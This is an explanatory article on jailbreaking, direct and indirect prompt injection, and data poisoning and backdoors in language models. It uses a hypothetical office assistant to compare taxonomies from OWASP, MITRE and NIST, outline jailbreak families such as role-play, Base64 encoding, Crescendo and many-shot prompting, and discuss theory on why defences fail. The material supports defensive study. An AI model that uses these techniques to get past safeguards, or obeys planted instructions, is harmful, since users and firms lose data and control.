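# Prompt injection and jailbreaking as attacks on language model guardrails, and their combination with data poisoning

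## Language models, their guardrails and the three kinds of attack

Jailbreaking, prompt injection and data poisoning are attacks on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A jailbreak gets a model to break its safety rules. A prompt injection makes it follow instructions that it should ignore, often ones that a stranger planted in a web page or an email. Data poisoning corrupts the material that a model learns from or looks things up in. These attacks matter more now that companies connect models to mailboxes, files and payment systems, where a wrong output can trigger an unwanted action.

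### From prompt to action

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, adds that token to the sequence and predicts again, as Xu and Parhi explain in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025). The prompt is the text the model starts from, and the user usually writes only a small part of it.

A hypothetical office assistant reads an employee's email, searches the firm's shared document store and can send messages. An employee in accounts asks it to reply to a supplier about a late payment. The application begins the model's input with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which might explain what the assistant is for and forbid it to disclose salary records. The employee's request comes next. The application then searches the document store and adds the passages that match best, a technique called retrieval-augmented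 generation (RAG). It may also add agent memory, which consists of notes the assistant saved in an earlier session. *MemLineage* (2026), a proposal for securing such notes, models the memory as a store that both the application and the agent can write to, with a search step that inserts a limited number of entries into the next prompt.

The supplier's email arrives by another route, as the result of a tool call. A tool is a program that the model calls by producing text that names the tool and supplies its inputs. The application runs the program. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, the application then appends the tool's response to the conversation as a new message and runs the model again, until the model produces a message that ends its turn. A model that acts through tools in this way is an agent. The office assistant might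 fetch the email in one round, look up the invoice in another and send the reply in a third, with nobody watching in between.

OpenAI's format gives each message a role, such as developer, user or tool. The application sets that role, so the model cannot give a message more authority by changing it. OpenAI also ranks its own rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's above the user's. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some, so the supplier's email is only information. But following this ranking is learned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that its production models did not yet fully follow the rules. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, the US standards institute NIST (2025) attributes many of the weaknesses to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data.

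### The layers of guardrails

A guardrail is any measure meant to keep a model within its rules. The office assistant has five layers of guardrails, starting inside the model and working outwards.

The first guardrail is safety training. After a model has learned from a very large body of text, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on human comparisons between answers, which gives it a tendency to refuse certain requests. This tendency applies to whatever the model reads, including the email and the retrieved documents. However, it is only a tendency shaped by the training examples, and it gives the model no way to check who wrote a passage. It also does not cover the firm's private rules.

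Developers put their own rules in the system prompt and can make them as specific as the job requires, such as a ban on disclosing salary records or replying to unknown addresses. These rules can cover situations that the model's makers never considered, but they work only as long as the model follows them, because the software does not enforce instructions written in English.

Filters are separate from the model they protect. An input filter examines text before it reaches the model, and an output filter examines what the model produces. Many filters are themselves language models trained or prompted to classify text as harmful, while others search for keywords or improbable strings of characters. A filter can stop a dangerous answer even after the main model has complied. NIST notes that attackers can defeat these detectors too, and that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model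 it monitors. In the case of the office assistant, a filter that examines only the wording of a request to forward an invoice has no way to distinguish the employee from a thief who writes the same words.

Tool permissions apply to the action instead. In *AgentGuard* (2026), an access-control system for agents, a small client program intercepts each tool call and sends the details to a server, which allows or denies the call based on written rules, a language model's check, or a person's decision. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) treats least privilege as the basic design rule, meaning that an agent should hold only the permissions its current task needs and lose them afterwards. Developers can also run tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage. This layer can still work when the model fails, since an assistant with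 no tool for deleting files cannot delete any, whatever it has read. The layer's weak point is the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into using its legitimate permissions for the outsider's ends. The office assistant has to be able to send email, so a rule that merely allows it to send email won't stop it from sending one that an attacker asked for.

That leaves human approval, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends for any high-impact operation. How well approval protects the user depends largely on what the user approves. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares two designs in a formal model. In one, a user, Alice, approves the next use of the sending tool, whatever the message contains, and an injected instruction can use her approval to send out private data. In the other,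 she approves the exact message, and an injected call goes through only if it sends that same message.

Exact approval is clearly better in theory, but it assumes that Alice reads what she approves. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked users for permission before running commands or changing files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that followed. Users approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so that figure alone does not show that users are careless. A test that Hyrax reports second-hand gives stronger evidence. People caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). The human rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic ran the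 test and makes the classifier, which is a reason for some caution. The same account reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that people review well enough when requests are rare and worth reading.

### Where each attack enters

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce or do something its safety rules forbid. Suppose the employee wants a convincing fake letter from a bank. The assistant refuses, so the employee rewords the request until it complies. The attacker here needs only ordinary access to the assistant, and the harm falls on whoever receives the letter.

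Direct prompt injection is user input that overrides the developer's instructions. The same employee might type something that leads the assistant to ignore the rule about salary records, in which case the firm is the victim. Safety training helps little here, because salaries are not a dangerous subject in general and the rule exists only in the system prompt. A single message can be both a jailbreak and a direct prompt injection, and writers disagree about where to draw the line between them.

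In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page, an email, a file or a tool result. For example, an attacker who never uses the assistant might pose as a supplier and send an email containing text that tells the assistant to send certain documents elsewhere. NIST calls the capability this requires "resource control", the power to change something that the model will later take in, and observes that the person harmed is often the system's own user. Here, that is the employee, who had only asked for a reply about an invoice.

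Data poisoning means planting harmful material in the data from which a model learns or retrieves. A person with permission to upload to the shared document store could leave a page giving a false bank account for the supplier. The page need not contain any instruction. It sits there until somebody asks a question that it matches, and the assistant then repeats it as fact. (NIST reserves the term for training data and files poisoned document stores under indirect prompt injection.)

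Poisoning can also happen long before the firm buys its assistant. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, point out that language models learn in several stages, from pre-training on bulk text to fine-tuning and training on human preferences, and that an attacker could poison the data at each stage. The datasets are too large and varied for anyone to inspect every sample, and large networks can memorise a few odd examples without getting noticeably worse at everything else.

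That last property makes backdoors possible. A backdoor is hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Xu and Parhi list normal performance on clean input as one mark of a robust backdoor, so the firm could test its assistant for weeks and notice nothing wrong. The hidden behaviour may be a single wrong answer, or it may affect all of the model's refusals. NIST describes triggers that work as a universal jailbreak, switching off refusals for anyone who knows the trigger.

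| Attack | Who attacks | Who bears the harm | When it enters | Layer it chiefly defeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | Mostly people outside the conversation | Use | Safety training and filters |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The developer or the firm | Use | System prompt rules |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider who can write something the model reads | The user and the firm | Use, sometimes after waiting in storage | System prompt rules, then broad tool permissions |
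| Poisoned documents or memory | Anyone who can write to the store | Whoever relies on the answer | Storage | Filters, since the text can look ordinary |
| Poisoned training data, including backdoors | Anyone who can get material into the training set | Potentially every user of the model | Training | Safety training |

The outer layers work better against some of these attacks than others. If the firm let its assistant write only to addresses already in its records, the injected email would achieve much less, however persuasive its wording. The same restriction would not help against the false bank account, because the employee wants the supplier's details and the assistant is meant to fetch them.

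The attacks can also be combined, or one can lead to another. An email containing injected instructions might lead the assistant to save a false note in its memory. When the assistant retrieves the note in a later session, the email is no longer in the prompt, so the injection has become a case of poisoning. An email might also contain the trigger for a backdoor that somebody else planted during training.

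### Threat models and success rates

Judging how dangerous these attacks are requires a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, what they can access and what they know. Their knowledge can range from the model's complete inner workings to only its replies. The hardest attacker to defend against is usually an adaptive one, who knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it. For jailbreaks, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define a threat model by a criterion of success, a distribution of harmful requests and a set of conditions on how the attack may proceed. A similar threat model for the office assistant might specify an outsider who can send ten emails, cannot read the system prompt, and succeeds if a contract reaches an outside address.

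The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or of test scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate depends heavily on which of the two is counted. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An email that works one time in a hundred has about a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred tries.

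Published comparisons have mixed the two. Chouldechova and colleagues examine one that reported 89% success for a jailbreak method called Generation Exploitation and 31% for another, GCG. Generation Exploitation had 392 responses to each request, from which a scoring program picked the most promising, while GCG had one. A method with only a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses 98% of the time. The same researchers then gave the model Llama 2 7B Chat harmful requests without a jailbreak and drew 50 responses to each at a very high randomness setting. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in a large earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a slightly different judge.

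The other weak point is the judge, the person or program that decides whether each response counts as a success. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is the judge's true-positive rate times α, plus its false-positive rate times (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems against which attacks truly succeed half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured success rate is 60% for one system and 46% for the other, only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on their outputs.

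In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (attacking a system to test it) and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then ran eight common evaluators on the same outputs from one jailbreak method. On the newer of two Llama models, the measured attack success rate was 1.9% with one evaluator and 7.7% with another, while a human annotator put it at 5.0%. The two evaluators also disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. The 7.7% figure came largely from a moderation tool that flagged refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Attacks on agents are often easier to score, since a log can show, for example, whether the agent leaked a contract.

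### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A success rate depends on the attacker, the target and the judge, so it does not transfer easily to other combinations. Still, only experiments allow a controlled comparison, such as one of the same assistant with and without a filter. A successful attack in the laboratory proves that a weakness exists, but if every attack fails, the result covers only the attacks tried. NIST warns that such tests may underestimate attackers with more time, resources or luck. The results also describe a model at the time of testing, and developers replace models quickly.

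Classifications by surveys and official bodies help designers find routes of attack they have overlooked, but a type of attack described in a dozen papers may never have harmed anyone. If their assumptions fit real systems, theoretical arguments can show that no defence of a certain type will be complete, but they seldom show what resources an attack would require.

Case reports cover products in real use, with all their layers in place, and can show that an attack got through every layer. But they come only from people who looked for attacks and chose to publish, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate of attack. Measurements in the wild come closer to a rate by counting planted instructions on web pages or suspicious requests in a provider's logs. They mostly count attempts, and only those that a detector recognised, so they would miss a poisoned document that worked undetected.

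## How surveys and official bodies classify the attacks

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, coined the name "prompt injection" in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, a website joins what a visitor types to a database command, so a visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can get the database to run it. Willison saw the same mistake in programs that paste a user's text after the developer's instructions and send both to a model, as he explains in a passage quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. Databases have a reliable remedy, the parameterised query, which delivers the command and the visitor's text separately. The security non-profit OWASP acknowledges that language models have no clean equivalent, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells tests for AI agents.

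In the original form of prompt injection, the attacker typed the instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) described the indirect form, in which a third party plants them.

### The dispute over jailbreaking

Many people then began to use "prompt injection" for jailbreaks as well. Willison (2024) objected that the two are different. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application through untrusted text that the application joins to a trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself. If no untrusted text has been joined to a trusted prompt, he does not count the attack as prompt injection.

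That condition is necessary but not sufficient for prompt injection. When the employee in the earlier example asks the office assistant for a fake bank letter, the application also joins the request to a system prompt. The request is still a jailbreak by Willison's definitions, because it targets the model's safety training rather than the firm's rules.

Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, writes that he used to consider jailbreaking a type of prompt injection, one that gets a chatbot to break its provider's terms of service. He changed his mind after a discussion that began when the researcher Riley Goodside showed an attack using invisible text and Pliny the Prompter, a well-known jailbreaker, questioned whether it counted as injection. Willison and Greshake both joined in to explain the difference, according to Learn Prompting.

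OWASP has kept the broader usage. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines the vulnerability as input changing the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, and treats jailbreaking as the form of prompt injection in which the model disregards its safety protocols entirely. OWASP (2026) replaced that edition in August, and Respan's summary of the new text classifies jailbreaking more specifically as a subset of direct injection.

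A definition based on effect also covers accidents. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a company hides an instruction in a job advertisement to catch applications written by AI, and an honest applicant who asks a model to improve a CV triggers it unknowingly. A team that looks only for attackers would probably miss this case, which is a point in favour of OWASP's approach. But the approach also puts problems with different remedies under one heading. OWASP concedes in the same entry that developers can build safeguards into system prompts and input handling to counter injection, but that preventing jailbreaks takes continuing updates to the model's training. OWASP therefore still separates the two attacks within its single category, much as Willison does. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* attributes several breaches in 2025 to teams that defended against both attacks in the same way,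 though Promptfoo sells security testing and has a reason to stress the point.

MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains widely used catalogues of hacking techniques, gives jailbreaking its own entry in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI, although it is sometimes grouped with OWASP in this dispute. *LLM Jailbreak* covers any way of getting a model past its safety behaviour or guardrails, including changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which involves no prompt. *LLM Prompt Injection* is a separate entry with direct, indirect and triggered forms. Triggered injections take effect when a user takes some action or a system event occurs. The two entries overlap, since MITRE's *Direct* lists generating harmful content as one purpose of direct injection, and *LLM Jailbreak* lists overriding earlier instructions as a jailbreak strategy.

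MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) also records what an attacker gains from each technique. It lists sixteen "tactics", or attacker goals, such as initial access, persistence and exfiltration (getting data out). MITRE describes prompt injection as a possible foothold for later steps and jailbreaking as a way to evade defences or gain higher permissions. This helps a defender work out what an attacker might do next. For example, someone investigating a strange reply from the office assistant would also check whether it had saved anything to memory or called a tool.

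NIST put jailbreaking under direct prompt injection in the January 2024 edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Willison (2024) called this a misclassification in a short post of the same title. For a firm, applying the 2025 edition's notion of "resource control" means asking who can write to each source its assistant reads.

The table applies the three sets of definitions to the office assistant, plus one case that involves no prompt.

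| Case | Willison | OWASP | MITRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee rewords a request until the assistant writes a fake bank letter | Jailbreaking | Direct injection, of the jailbreaking kind | Jailbreak, and arguably direct injection |
| An employee gets the assistant to ignore the rule about salary records | Prompt injection | Direct injection | Direct injection, and arguably jailbreak |
| A supplier's email tells the assistant to send documents elsewhere | Prompt injection | Indirect injection | Indirect injection |
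| Someone retrains a downloaded model so that it stops refusing | Jailbreaking, on a broad reading | Data and model poisoning (2026 edition) | Jailbreak |

All three agree about the supplier's email, which is the more worrying case for most firms, but they disagree about attacks by users. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* takes a sensible middle position, treating prompt injection and jailbreaking as distinct techniques that can each enable the other. For instance, an injected email might contain a jailbreak to bypass the guardrails that would stop the model from carrying out a harmful instruction.

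The border between injection and poisoning is less settled and less debated. Suppose someone alters a page in the office assistant's document store. NIST classifies this as indirect injection. OWASP's 2025 entry on injection includes a similar scenario, provided that the page contains instructions. According to Respan, the 2026 entry on poisoning extends to data that a system retrieves. OWASP also has a separate entry for weaknesses in similarity search, some of which attackers can exploit even if the retrieved text contains no instructions. Xu and Parhi sort attacks by the phase of a model's life. They discuss poisoned document stores alongside backdoors, among attacks on training, although the attacker plants the page after training has ended. If a firm assigns injection and poisoning to different teams, it could easily leave no one responsible for the document store.

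### Families of jailbreaks

MITRE lists nine common strategies for writing jailbreak prompts and says there are others. Grouping the prompts by the principle they exploit is more useful than collecting their wordings, since developers keep blocking known prompts and attackers keep rewriting them.

Role-play and false context place the forbidden answer in a setting where it seems to belong, such as a screenplay, a lesson or a security researcher's work. Models have learned from a great deal of fiction and professional writing in which such material is normal, and they cannot check whether the user's story is true. MITRE lists a variant in which the user claims the model must comply to finish the task, or even to follow safety guidelines, so that its training to be helpful conflicts with its training to refuse.

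A user can disguise a request by translating it, replacing the telling words with euphemisms or encoding it in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. A capable model can often still recover the meaning, but a filter that searches for dangerous words finds none. Safety training probably also includes fewer examples in rare languages and encodings than in plain English. The user can also ask for the answer as a table or as code, since a strict format leaves little room for a refusal.

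Users can also split a request into parts that look harmless separately, so that the harmful meaning appears only when the model combines them. A filter that judges each part alone is likely to miss it. In OWASP's example, which is a prompt injection, an applicant scatters pieces of an instruction through a CV, and the model evaluating the CV combines them and recommends the applicant. The same technique works in a conversation.

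Gradual escalation, a method known as Crescendo, spreads the attack over several turns. The user starts with a harmless request and moves towards the forbidden subject in small steps. The model's earlier answers remain in its input, and its earlier cooperation makes further cooperation more likely. MITRE's advice on "affirmation" relies on a similar effect, in which a prompt that ends with a word of agreement can lead the model to continue as if it had already agreed.

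An attack that uses a long run of examples exploits a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without retraining. The user fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real question at the end. With enough examples, the model may follow the pattern instead of refusing. The method requires a model that accepts long inputs, and it is not among MITRE's nine strategies.

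In an automated search, a program generates candidate prompts, tests them and keeps the ones that come closest to success. MITRE distinguishes programs that automate human strategies such as role-play from programs that optimise a string of tokens directly, which often produces nonsense. Nonsense strings can work because developers train models on meaningful language and have little reason to include examples of refusing such strings. Keeping a model's weights secret does not prevent all automated searches, because some need only the model's replies.

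The families overlap, and one prompt can use several of them. None covers the jailbreaks MITRE describes in which people have a copy of the model's weights. These people can retrain the model to refuse less, edit it, or remove the parts that support refusal, and some then share the result in public model collections. Better filters on a company's own service don't affect those copies.

### Channels and goals of injection

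In indirect injection, the attacker must first get malicious text in front of the model, so lists of these attacks tend to start with how the text gets there. MITRE's *Indirect* category names databases and websites as sources and notes that the planted text may be hidden from the user.

Web pages, emails and files are the simplest channels because outsiders routinely write them. SC Media mentions product reviews, formatting code and metadata (the descriptive information attached to a file) as places to hide instructions. A person sees only the displayed page, but the model may receive everything the software extracts from it, so OWASP does not require an injection to be visible or readable to humans. Images can also carry instructions past a filter that reads only text. OWASP's 2026 edition extends the entry to instructions in audio files as well.

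Tool descriptions are easier to overlook. A model needs a description of each tool before it can call it, so whoever writes the description also writes part of the prompt. Many applications now connect to outside tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for this purpose. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) points out that every new server adds something that the model reads without a trust boundary. (Invicti sells security software.)

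An injection can reach a model from inside the system, through memory or other agents. A saved note can carry an injection into later sessions, as in the earlier example of the office assistant. When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, so an agent that has read a malicious page may repeat the injected instruction in its report. The second agent then receives the instruction from another part of the system rather than from an outside source.

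In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 37 attack papers by which of the three traditional aims of computer security the attacks targeted. Thirty papers covered attacks on integrity, which make the system do or say something it should not. Four covered attacks on confidentiality, which leak data, and two covered attacks on availability, which trap a model in overlong reasoning.

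The integrity heading covers both unauthorised actions, such as running a command or making a transfer, and false answers. In six of the papers, the attacks tampered with scores from systems that review or grade documents, where the only damage is a wrong judgement. Leaks often need an unauthorised action as well, because the data must leave by some route, and a rule against sending email would not block every route. In an example from OWASP, hidden instructions on a web page lead a model to include an image link in its summary, and the link carries the user's private conversation to an outside address.

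Persistence is usually a means to one of these ends. An attacker who plants a note in memory wants it to cause a leak or a false answer later. Persistence still deserves its own category because it changes the clean-up. Closing the conversation is not enough, and someone has to find and remove the note.

### What the February 2026 survey covered

Wang and colleagues searched Google Scholar by hand until October 20, 2025. They used two search phrases for attacks and three for defences, and excluded papers on jailbreaking agents and on agent safety in general. They kept papers about language models without tools if the method could also apply to agents. They ended up with 37 papers on attacks and 41 on defences.

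The exclusion follows Willison's distinction in practice, and it shows that the choice of terms affects which evidence a survey covers. Under OWASP's definition, the survey would have had to include the large literature on jailbreaks. A search on a few phrases can also miss papers that use other names for the same attack. The 41 are a reasonable sample of published defences, but the list may not be complete.

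Of the 41 defences, 18 work on text, by filtering it or by marking off instructions from data. Seven change the model or monitor its internal activity, and 16 control what the agent does with its tools. All 41 protect integrity, and 17 also protect confidentiality. None protects availability, which an attacker could target by running up a firm's bill or keeping its agent in a loop.

Wang and colleagues most stress the gap in handling tasks where the agent must decide its next step from something it reads. Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to pay a supplier's invoice if the amount matches the order, using the account number in the email. The email then legitimately influences the payment. A defence that lets only the employee's own words determine the action will block the task. Wang and colleagues found that 34 of the 41 defences cannot support such tasks, and some of the other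 seven need a person to step in.

These tasks also give attackers subtler options than issuing a new command. Wang and colleagues distinguish five:

- switching the agent to a different tool;
- changing a detail such as the account number;
- making a false condition look true;
- corrupting a calculation, such as which of several prices is lowest;
- abusing an explicit instruction to follow what a document says.

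In the second, third and fourth cases, the agent may use exactly the tool the user expected. A check on whether the agent may make payments would then find nothing wrong, even though the money goes to the wrong place. The survey's own trial of eight defences supports this, as the stronger ones were far better at stopping attacks that switched the tool than attacks that changed a detail. But the trial used only GPT-4o-mini, a small model far less capable than the best current ones.

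Research on attacks has also moved faster than the standard tests. In 14 of the 37 attack papers, a program searched for effective attack text, but all five test collections in the survey used fixed templates. Four of the five judged success mainly by exact matches to an expected output, tool call or final state, which can miss an attack that achieves its aim in a slightly different way. Both problems tend to make defences look stronger than they are.

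Only six defences can locate an injection more precisely than a whole message or the general division between instructions and data, so most risk discarding useful material along with the harmful part. Thirty-three add computation, and ten rely on a person to set policies or approve data transfers. Wang and colleagues do not say how much of this work users would accept or do well.

### Frequency and severity

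The number of known techniques, like the number of papers, is a poor guide to real harm. *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods*, a poster from the security company CrowdStrike, lists more than 185 named techniques. A longer list helps testers avoid blind spots, but one simple technique could account for most real attacks.

MITRE's maturity grades reflect real use a little more closely. ATLAS marks techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized. In May 2026, PromptRiskDB, an independent copy of the catalogue, showed prompt injection as "realized" and jailbreaking only as "demonstrated". MITRE notes in its own entry that people openly publish jailbreak prompts known to work, so the lower grade does not mean that jailbreaking is rare. The grades don't measure how often anyone uses a technique or how much damage it does.

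Expert concern and recorded incidents diverged widely in OWASP's 2026 ranking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection came first but would have fallen out of the top ten on incident counts alone. The community vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and incidents for one quarter. OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public sources and found enough detail to classify 6,639.

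OWASP attributes the difference to teams' defensive efforts, which leave fewer successful attacks to record. Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that defences are working. This may be partly right, but the count doesn't prove it. Victims may not notice an injection, or may keep it private. Whoever files the report may also classify it by the result, such as a data leak, and leave out the cause. How worried a firm should be depends heavily on which explanation is right.

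Severity depends more on the application than on the type of attack. OWASP says the impact of an injection varies with the business setting and with how much the model can do on its own. A hidden instruction to forward a contract is a nuisance in a program that only summarises web pages, but a serious breach in an assistant that can search the firm's files and send email. OWASP now covers the dangers of such agents in a separate list, first published in December 2025, so a firm that uses one has two relevant OWASP lists to consult.

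## Theoretical arguments on why the attacks work

### One stream of tokens

The office assistant's system prompt, the employee's request, the retrieved passages and the supplier's email all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. The model converts every token into an embedding, a list of numbers, in the same way regardless of its source, so the word "send" gets the same embedding whether the developer or the supplier wrote it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) compared collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages. Between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in the prompts also occurred in the messages, depending on how the model splits text into tokens.

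The model then applies attention, a calculation that updates each position with a weighted sum over the positions so far. When the assistant is about to produce a tool call, that sum includes contributions from both the system prompt and the email. The model needs the email's contribution to answer a question about the invoice, but the calculation has no mechanism for excluding the email's commands while keeping its facts.

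Applications mark where each message begins and who sent it, but the markers are also tokens, and the model has to learn what they mean. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well models learn this. They wrapped identical web text in different role markers and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify the role. They then gave models text that sounded like a user but was marked as tool output. In one model, the probe assigned a probability of 88% to user text and 9% to tool output, so the style had outweighed the marker. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. Outsiders can therefore still imitate a user's style even if the application stops them from inserting real markers.

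### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL injection is possible when a website inserts a visitor's text into a command before the database parses it, which means working out which parts are instructions and which are values. If the website looks up customers by name, a visitor can type characters that end the name early and start a new command.

With a parameterised query, the website sends the command with an empty slot for the name. The database parses the command, which fixes its structure, and only then inserts the name. A name that looks like a command is therefore treated as a name and matches no customer, so the programmer does not have to foresee what attackers might type.

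A language model has no parsing step that finishes before untrusted text, such as an email, arrives. For this reason, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned developers in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the NCSC's statement by David C, explains that a model does not distinguish between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions, or mark which text is data, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology does not have.

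He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection. Developers should therefore reduce the likelihood of attacks and the damage they can do, and if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. He also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases, and safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

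Pant and colleagues prefer a comparison with buffer overflows, in which an attacker gets a computer to run data in its memory as code. No single measure solved that problem. Over roughly three decades, engineers combined safer programming languages, hardware that blocks code from running in marked areas of memory, and several other measures. ASIDE, an experimental design that gives instruction tokens and data tokens different embeddings, is a partial equivalent for models. An outsider cannot forge that difference by typing, but the model still has to learn to treat the two kinds of token differently.

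### Two causes of jailbreaks

The shared stream helps explain why a model follows instructions from a third party. It explains less about jailbreaks, in which the user is entitled to give instructions but the model's training should have led it to refuse the particular request. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes that most later work has adopted.

Wei and colleagues called one explanation for why jailbreaks work "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing would conflict with the first two aims. They tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. GPT-4 complied with 7 when the prompt told it to begin with an agreeable opening, but with only 2 when the prescribed opening was a neutral greeting. It gave 8 harmful answers when the prompt ruled out the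 usual wording of refusals, and none when the prompt reversed those rules.

The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from a much wider range of text before safety training than during it, so it acquires abilities that the safety training doesn't cover. Base64 encoding gave the clearest example. GPT-4 understood encoded requests and gave harmful answers to 34% of them, while the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them and gave harmful answers to 3%. The more capable model was more vulnerable to this attack, although some role-play attacks showed the opposite pattern.

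Wei and colleagues argued that larger models and more data would not remove either cause. The conflict between objectives is built into the training. The training of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, penalised it for drifting too far from its original predictions even while it was learning to be safe. Safety training also has to cover each new ability a model gains. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that cannot decode Base64, for example, will not catch a request written in it.

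For each of the 32 requests, at least one of Wei and colleagues' 28 methods worked on GPT-4, and the same was true of Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Those models and success rates are long out of date. The explanation is less dated, but it is still a hypothesis because Wei and colleagues could not inspect how either model was trained. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines the two causes by examining which domains of language each stage of training covered, and acknowledges that the specific reasons for the failures remain poorly understood.

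*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) provides evidence for mismatched generalisation by examining attacks that combine techniques a model can resist one at a time. If safety training had taught the model a general principle, combining the techniques should make little difference. However, the combination can also put more pressure on the model to be helpful, so an attack's success does not clearly show which of the two causes is responsible.

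*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) gives a mathematical argument about competing objectives. It describes the ideal behaviour on harmful inputs by one function and the ideal behaviour on benign inputs by another. The model's own function is analytic, which means it is so smooth that its values on one small region fix its values everywhere in the connected space around it. If the model matches the ideal for harmful inputs exactly, it must therefore follow that same function on benign inputs, where the ideal is different, so no single set of weights can match both ideals exactly. However, an analytic function can come very close to two different targets in two separate regions, so the proof does not show that the conflict has to be large.

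### What the impossibility results prove

Other researchers have tried to show that some kinds of defence can never be complete. How much each result matters in practice depends on its assumptions.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a trained model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

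P is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the bad and good parts, and α is the weight of the bad part before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training makes α small. But a prompt changes the weights in the way that evidence changes a belief, and each sentence that is more typical of the bad part increases its share. Suppose the two parts differ by at least β per sentence, measured as the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Then there is a prompt that brings the model's average behaviour to within ε of the bad part's level, and its length in sentences is

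(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Rough estimates for Llama models put log 1/α between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. If log 1/α is 18, the bad part has a weight of about one in 66 million. With β at 5 and ε at 0.1, the formula still gives an attack prompt of only four to five sentences. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds fewer than two sentences. A protective system prompt also has limited effect, because the attack only has to grow roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length.

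The theorem does not apply if training removes the behaviour altogether (α = 0). A strict limit on prompt length could also prevent the attack, and the proof does not cover methods that adjust a model's internal activity while it runs. The mixture itself is the most doubtful assumption. The bad part has to stay bad after every possible prompt, and nobody knows how to extract such a part from a real model. Wolf and colleagues substituted a copy of Llama 2 fine-tuned to behave badly, and they tested traits such as agreeableness rather than dangerous knowledge.

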